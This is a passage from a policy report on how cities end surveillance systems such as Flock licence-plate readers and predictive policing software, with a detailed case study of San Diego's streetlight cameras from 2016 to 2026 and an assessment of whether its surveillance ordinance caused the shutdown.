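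When the contract in Fort Wayne, Indiana, came up for renewal, weeks of study and public comment followed, and the council then voted 8 to 0, with one member absent, to stop using the readers, according to Green's *Fort Wayne City Council rejects Flock camera contract* (2026). San Diego's council also voted unanimously to stop, as DeFlock The USA's *San Diego Ends Flock Contract* (2026) reported that November. In Los Angeles, the police department declined to renew, objecting to terms that gave Flock ownership of the data. But it kept negotiating, and in September a spokesperson said the two sides had not reached a deal. Campaigners should be slow to count a refusal to renew as a victory, because it can be a bargaining position.

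The police case for the cameras deserves a better test than it has had. Kraham said that plate readers had been "a vital part of hundreds of police investigations" in Binghamton, including murders and sexual assaults, and that the police did not share data with immigration officers. If even a few of those cases depended on the cameras, ending the contract is a serious loss. But he did not say how many cases police would have failed to solve without them. The 161 mistakes in Los Angeles over two months are also hard to judge without the total number of alerts. They would be about 80 per cent of 200 alerts, but less than 1 per cent of 20,000.

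Researchers could use the wave of cancellations to compare cities that switched off their cameras in August 2026 with similar cities that kept them, tracking how many stolen cars police recover and how many violent crimes they solve. The two groups will differ in other ways, but the results would still be more useful than a mayor's list of arrests.

### What a real halt involves

After a vote to stop the system, the cameras may still be recording, and officers may still be able to search records of last year's journeys. A complete shutdown in the city with the cameras would have five parts.

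| Task | What the city does | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Cut access | Switches off the cameras and closes every account, including those of other agencies | The date of the last recording and the last search |
| Deal with stored data | Deletes it, except for records that a case or complaint needs | How many records remain, and why |
| Trace copies | Tells the supplier and every recipient to delete theirs | The list of recipients and their replies |
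| Put harm right | Reviews past decisions and compensates people | How many decisions changed, and how much the city paid |
| Control replacements | Sends any product that does the same job through the same approval | New contracts, grants and trials |

The city should cut off access to the records first, because it can do that in an afternoon and reverse it if a court disagrees. Deletion needs more care, because some records may be evidence in a trial, including evidence that clears the defendant, and a driver suing over a wrongful stop may need the record of the false alert. But keeping every record for that reason would preserve most of what the vote was meant to end. A city that records a million plates a day and keeps the records for a year has 365 million. If 2,000 open cases each need 50 records, it has to keep only 100,000, or about 0.03 per cent. It can move those to an archive outside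 the police department, give access only for the case concerned, and delete each batch when its case ends.

Copies are harder to deal with, because the city may not know who has them. Another police force may have downloaded search results, and the supplier may have used the images to train its software. The argument in Los Angeles was partly about this, and the department's chief information officer, Dean Gialamas, said the sticking point was who owns the data and what happens to it after collection. A city should settle both before it signs a contract, while it still has bargaining power.

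Organisations usually neglect the people a system has already harmed. In most of the cases that Johnson and colleagues studied, the owner did not revisit past decisions. Employers did not look again at the applications their software had rejected, and Oregon did not reopen closed child-welfare cases. The British exam boards were an exception and replaced every grade the algorithm had set. Compensation was even rarer. The Dutch government paid €30,000 to each family that an algorithm had falsely accused of benefits fraud. Arkansas paid $460,000 to three people whose home care it had cut, and the algorithm's supplier contributed nothing. Hundreds of others in the same position received no compensation.

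An agency can avoid the Arkansas result by using its own records to find the people affected, as it should after a successful appeal. If the city with the fraud score stops using it, the city already has the names of the 750 people a year it investigated without finding fraud.

### How systems come back

A company that loses one customer can sell the same product to another, sometimes under a new name. PredPol sold software that predicted where crimes would happen. A month after the Los Angeles police stopped using the software, PredPol renamed itself Geolitica and replaced its slogan, "The Predictive Policing Company", with "Data-Driven Community Policing". Palo Alto also dropped PredPol, but public records showed that dozens of other American cities still had contracts, many previously undisclosed. In 2023 SoundThinking, another police supplier, bought some of Geolitica's technology, and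 it was still maintaining versions of the software when Johnson and colleagues wrote.

A city that shuts down a surveillance system can undermine its own decision by hiring another supplier. In August 2026, Tempe, Arizona, shut down all 33 of its Flock licence plate readers and said it would not hire another company to replace them. It had originally planned to do so, according to *Cities are kicking out Flock. The surveillance might be here to stay* (Centers, 2026). In Los Angeles, the police commissioners left open the possibility of new plate reader contracts, but voted in July to require public input and their own approval for any such contract, whoever the supplier is.

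A ban therefore has to describe what a system does, not just name a brand. A ban on "Flock cameras" would allow an identical camera from a competitor. A ban on "any system that records the plates of passing vehicles" would also cover the competitor's camera, a neighbouring county's feed and a free trial, if it applied to using the records as well as owning the cameras. The city would also need a rule on police requests to private camera owners, the gap that San Francisco's police used.

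A stopped system may return for legitimate reasons, such as when a supplier corrects a fault or a rise in crime changes what residents want. Smart Check's developers had reason to think that more time would help, and a council that permanently bans a system because its first version was bad may give up a real benefit. But residents need protection against a system returning without their noticing, through a contract renewal on a long agenda or an unannounced software update.

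The resolution that ends a system should therefore record why it ended and what would have to change before anyone could propose it again. If the council stopped the fraud score because it was three times as harsh on single parents, the city should have to produce an independent test on new cases, with the results for single parents shown separately. If the council decided that the city should not score claimants at all, a more accurate score would be no reason to reopen the question. In either case, the score should stay off until the body that stopped it votes to restart it, after a new impact report and with claimants present.

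## A worked case: San Diego's streetlight cameras, 2016 to 2026

San Diego, a Californian city of about 1.4 million people on the Mexican border, has twice approved streetlight cameras and later switched them off. The first network began as a traffic project. The second needed approval under a surveillance ordinance that campaigners against the first had helped to write. The city council ended the second network on 16 November 2026.

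### A traffic project with cameras

In 2016 the council agreed to a proposal from the city's Sustainability Department to spend $30 million on energy-saving streetlights with sensors that would measure traffic and find empty parking spaces. According to *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026), a *San Diego Union-Tribune* article reposted by PANA, a group that works with immigrants and opposed the cameras, even the police took well over a year to realise that some 3,000 of the lights contained cameras. Police began using the footage in 2018.

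Council members could have refused the streetlights, but nobody asked them or the residents whether the police should have 3,000 cameras. According to Government Technology's *San Diego City Council Approves Smart Streetlights Network*, the public did not learn for years that the police could use the cameras.

According to the City of San Diego's *SDPD Receives City Council Approval to Use Smart Streetlight* (2023), the footage helped police investigate and solve more than 400 crimes, including 56 murders or attempted murders. One camera helped detectives find a man who had shot three restaurant workers, killing one. Another recorded a sheriff's deputy killing a man who was running away, and prosecutors later used the images to convict the deputy. Police also searched the footage 35 times for evidence against people suspected of crimes at the protests that followed George Floyd's murder in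 2020.

After a public outcry, the city shut the network down in late summer 2020. By then, civil rights groups, immigrant groups and technology specialists had formed the TRUST SD Coalition, which helped write the ordinance that took effect in September 2022. Their objections had a considerable effect, but only after the city had paid for the cameras, and residents were still paying interest on the loan in 2023. In June 2022, however, a grand jury, a panel of residents that examines local government, found no valid privacy concerns in the police's use of the streetlights and urged the city to bring them back.

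### The 2023 proposal

The ordinance required community meetings and a review by the volunteer Privacy Advisory Board before the council could vote. The board first met on 15 March 2023 and learned the same day that the police wanted 500 new cameras, this time with licence-plate readers.

The police presented the plan at nine community meetings. The closest thing to a turnout figure comes from a reader's comment under OB Rag's *San Diego's Privacy Board Recommends City Reject SDPD Purchase of Smart Streetlights* (2023). According to the comment, a police spokesperson said the department had heard from "about 200 citizens" and remained convinced. That would be one resident in 7,000. The board held two listening sessions and put a form online in English and Spanish. Its memo to the council, San Diego Privacy Advisory Board's *San Diego Police Department Proposal to Acquire Smart Streetlights*,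 reports 331 comments, of which 294 (89 per cent) opposed the plan. Neither figure is a good guide to what the whole city thought. The city provided no translation at any of the meetings, although District 8, which runs down to the border, was to get the most cameras.

On 22 June, all six board members present voted to recommend rejection, according to the San Diego Privacy Advisory Board's *Minutes of Meeting* (2023). Most of their reasons concerned missing information. The police had not named the supplier of the plate readers, so the board could not check whether that company shared data with immigration authorities. The impact report listed other places with such cameras but not how well they had worked there. It did not consider more patrols or simpler cameras, and stated only that no other supplier offered both functions in one product. The list of permitted purposes was vague and open-ended.

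The board also thought the chosen sites did not match the crime figures, since District 4 had the second-lowest number of crimes but was to get the third-highest number of cameras. This objection is weaker than the others. The police said they had based their choices on violent crime, particularly shootings, and a district can have few crimes overall but many shootings.

The missing supplier was partly the ordinance's fault, because the impact report must include the manufacturer's description of the product but comes before the call for proposals. The police named Ubicquia as the likely supplier of the cameras and promised to name any subcontractors "as the contracting process allows" (San Diego Police Department (2023), in *Department Response to Privacy Advisory Board Questions*). The ordinance does not excuse the rest. By the board's account, the police ignored its repeated offers to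 meet and help correct the documents, and stated in writing that they had no duty to answer many of its questions. The city says the police answered more than 100 questions and requests from the board. Brian Hofer of Oakland's privacy commission, who had advised San Diego on its rules, attended the June meeting and found the board "visibly frustrated" (Hofer (2023), in *It's Time for City Hall to Hit Reset on Surveillance Oversight*).

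On 1 August the council approved the cameras by 7 votes to 2 and the plate readers by 6 to 3. Dozens of people spoke, most of them against. Those in favour included relatives of victims of violence. Sean Elo-Rivera, the council president, voted against both and called going against the board "a bad look", because the council had unanimously appointed the board's members for their expertise.

By the test for token consultation, the council had a real role because it could have refused the plan in August or when it approved the contract in November. The community meetings do worse on that test. The police asked for 500 cameras in March and got permission for 500 in August, and the city did not credit any resident with changing the plan in its announcement. The board at least got some disclosure. The police named Ubicquia in reply to its questions, and by the August vote officials had also named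 Flock Safety as the supplier of the plate readers.

### Three hundred technologies and a board that could not meet

The ordinance also covered technology the city already used. By the city's count, about 300 technologies might need review, and the police used more than 70 of them. The board had taken ten weeks to review the streetlights, from receiving the documents to voting. Reviewing all 300 one at a time at that pace would have taken nearly 60 years.

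In July 2023 the council gave departments more time and narrowed the definition of surveillance. In January 2024 it amended the ordinance again, by 6 votes to 2. The majority argued that the ordinance extended review to uncontroversial things such as employees' key cards for city buildings (Axios, 2024). That complaint was sensible, because reviewing fewer such items gives the board more time to review cameras.

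By July 2024 so many of the board's nine seats were empty that it lacked a quorum and could not meet, according to KPBS's *San Diego's surveillance watchdog hobbled as mayor leaves vacancies unfilled* (2024). Privacy advocates blamed the mayor, Todd Gloria, and a former member accused his administration of delaying appointments on purpose. That same month, the police announced two controversial changes to the streetlight programme, when the board could not meet to review them. An ordinance that relies on volunteers needs a rule for empty seats, such as letting the council fill any that the mayor leaves vacant for 60 days.

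The new system had meanwhile gone wrong almost at once. Tamrat reported in the newspaper *Voice & Viewpoint* that outside agencies searched San Diego's plate data without authorisation nearly 13,000 times between 29 December 2023 and 17 January 2024, or about 650 times a day. Mayor Gloria later blamed a configuration error that had let in agencies "within the state of California". The Dispute Index's *San Diego plate reader internal affairs searches and shutoff vote* (2026) lists Border Patrol and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) among these agencies. Both accounts may be true, since federal agents also work in California, but a migrant who heard only the mayor's account would not have learned that immigration agencies were involved, the fact that mattered most to her.

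### The renewal of December 2025

In its budget for 2025–26, the council had allowed further use of the plate readers only if it approved the police's annual surveillance report, according to Inside San Diego's *City Council to Hold Annual Review of Highly Effective License Plate Reader*.

The board had resumed meeting, and on 5 November 2025 it advised the city to stop using Flock's readers. A week later the council's Public Safety Committee unanimously rejected that advice. The full council met on 9 December for nearly six hours of public comment and debate. KPBS's *San Diego City Council allows use of license plate reader technology* reports that hundreds of people spoke, most of them against the readers. The council then renewed the streetlight cameras by 6 votes to 2 and the readers by 5 to 3.

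Council members knew far more than their predecessors had in 2016. They knew about the outside searches, which the police chief, Scott Wahl, called "an honest miss", and they had the police's results. Since 2024 the readers had assisted more than 600 investigations and led to more than 420 arrests, and the police had recovered at least 20 guns and 440 stolen vehicles. Vehicle theft had fallen by 20 per cent between 2023 and 2024.

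These are substantial numbers, and even the members who opposed the readers accepted that the readers worked. But as with the facial recognition cameras in Croydon, the numbers don't show how much the readers added. The police had offered a better measure for the old network in 2023, when they estimated that 100 of its 400 cases would have gone unsolved without the footage. The board compared those 100 cases with a total of more than 500,000, or about one case in 5,000. That comparison understates the benefit, because most of the 500,000 cannot have been as serious as the murders on the police's list.

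Raul Campillo, who voted for the readers, argued that San Diego had one of the strictest use policies for the technology. He was right about storage, since the city kept plate data for 30 days, while the county sheriff kept it for a year and the nearby city of Escondido for two. The policy was looser about why the data could be accessed. It limited access to "official law enforcement purposes", which is close to the kind of wording the board had objected to in 2023.

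### Five weeks in autumn 2026

In June 2026, *A Flock license plate reader linked a San Diego man* (Marx and Hargrove, 2026) reported that a man had spent a month in jail for a crime he did not commit, because the police had misread a hit from a plate reader. He had been five miles away. But two days later, the council unanimously passed a budget that kept the readers (Gotta, 2026, *Mayor Gloria to sign City Council-passed budget, despite reservations*).

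On 13 October, Stephen Whitburn, who had voted for the readers in 2025, announced that he wanted to end the contract because he feared the data could help federal immigration enforcement. His change of position gave the council a majority against the contract (McWhinney, 2026, *Council Now Has Anti-Flock Majority*). Eight days later, a council committee voted to end the use of the readers, though the full council still had to agree and the mayor could veto the decision.

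On 12 November McWhinney published a second story, *San Diego Police Used Flock to Surveil Officers, Domestic Violence Victim*. The police suspected an officer of having a sexual relationship with a woman he had met on a domestic violence call. In August 2025 internal affairs investigators had the plate data searched for his private car and hers. The search did not place the two cars together. The investigators later got their evidence from his patrol car's location data, which put that car at her home.

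The police replied that their policy allowed such searches and that internal affairs had used the readers in six misconduct cases. That defence probably did more damage than admitting a breach would have. Gloria had assured residents in 2025 that the police logged and reviewed every search, but a reviewer checking for policy violations will not flag a search that the department believes is allowed. Even the police officers' union demanded that the city stop using the readers in non-criminal investigations of its members.

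Campillo and Marni von Wilpert then withdrew their support, which gave the opponents enough votes to override a veto. Gloria announced that he would not veto the decision. The council president, Joe LaCava, moved the annual review forward from December, and on 16 November the council voted 7 to 0 to end the plate readers, with two members absent. It voted 5 to 2 to end the streetlight cameras, according to NBC 7 San Diego's *San Diego City Council votes to end Flock contract* (2026), and renewed dozens of other police technologies the same night.

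### What the city switched off

By noon the next day every officer had lost access to the system, apart from two administrators who were winding it down. Flock confirmed on the Friday that it had deactivated its services and disconnected them from the cameras. The city is having all recordings deleted except those that officers had already saved as evidence. The cameras stayed on their poles (KPBS, *City Council withdraws SDPD's Flock authorization, but cameras remain*, 2026), but Ubicquia is to take them down at no cost to the city. San Diego appears to be the largest American city to have shut off such a network.

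The shutdown was quick and fairly complete. The 30-day storage limit made it easier, because the city had at most a month of plate records to delete, and those would have expired by mid-December anyway. But deleting them does not remove whatever the outside agencies kept from their 13,000 searches. It also may not undo any training of Ubicquia's computer vision model, since the police told the board in 2023 that the company would train it on data from the cameras.

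The vote does not rule out a third network either. The council would have to approve one, but it approved the second network within three years of the first shutdown, while the ordinance was in force and despite the board's opposition.

### Did the ordinance end the system?

The campaigners favour the view that the ordinance worked. It gave them a board that put the objections on record, meetings where they could recruit and a vote every year. Others will say that the misuse story and the Trump administration's immigration crackdown ended the cameras, and that the ordinance was incidental. The council's votes are the best evidence for deciding between these explanations.

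| Council vote | Streetlight cameras, for and against | Plate readers, for and against |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | 7–2 | 6–3 |
| December 2025 | 6–2 | 5–3 |
| November 2026 | 2–5 | 0–7 |

Between 2023 and 2025 the opponents gained no votes. The supporters' total fell by one each time only because eight members voted instead of nine. In those two years the board twice advised the city to reject or stop the readers, the public learned of the outside searches, and hundreds of people testified. If the procedure had been persuading anyone on the council, some effect should have been visible in December 2025.

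The reasons for the later changes came from outside the procedure. Whitburn cited federal immigration enforcement. Campillo and von Wilpert changed their positions after a journalist's story based on internal affairs records. Dozens of cities had dropped Flock over the summer, many of them without an ordinance like San Diego's, and San Diego had shut down its first network in 2020 without such an ordinance. The coalition also predated the ordinance, though the yearly hearings gave it something to organise around.

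People also overstate the effect of the misuse story. The opponents had their majority a month before it appeared, and a committee had already voted to end use of the readers. The story turned a narrow and perhaps vetoable decision into a unanimous one. Fear of immigration enforcement was the more important cause. The board had raised it in its 2023 memo, as had many commenters, and by 2026 it was much harder to dismiss as hypothetical.

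The ordinance did make one large difference by giving the readers a separate vote. In June they were one item in the citywide budget, and members who had voted against them in December joined everyone else in passing the budget. In November of the same year, the council voted on the readers alone. A member who had changed his mind in October could act on it within five weeks without delaying library funding, and the result bound the police, whereas Binghamton's council could only ask its mayor to act.

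So the reasons came from national politics and the press, and the ordinance required a decision that those reasons could influence. The advisory stages achieved much less for the work that went into them. The board's questions led to two suppliers being named. It also warned about vague purposes and data sharing well before either became a scandal, but the council overruled it in 2023 and again in 2025. A city that wants to copy San Diego with limited capacity should begin with the separate yearly vote.
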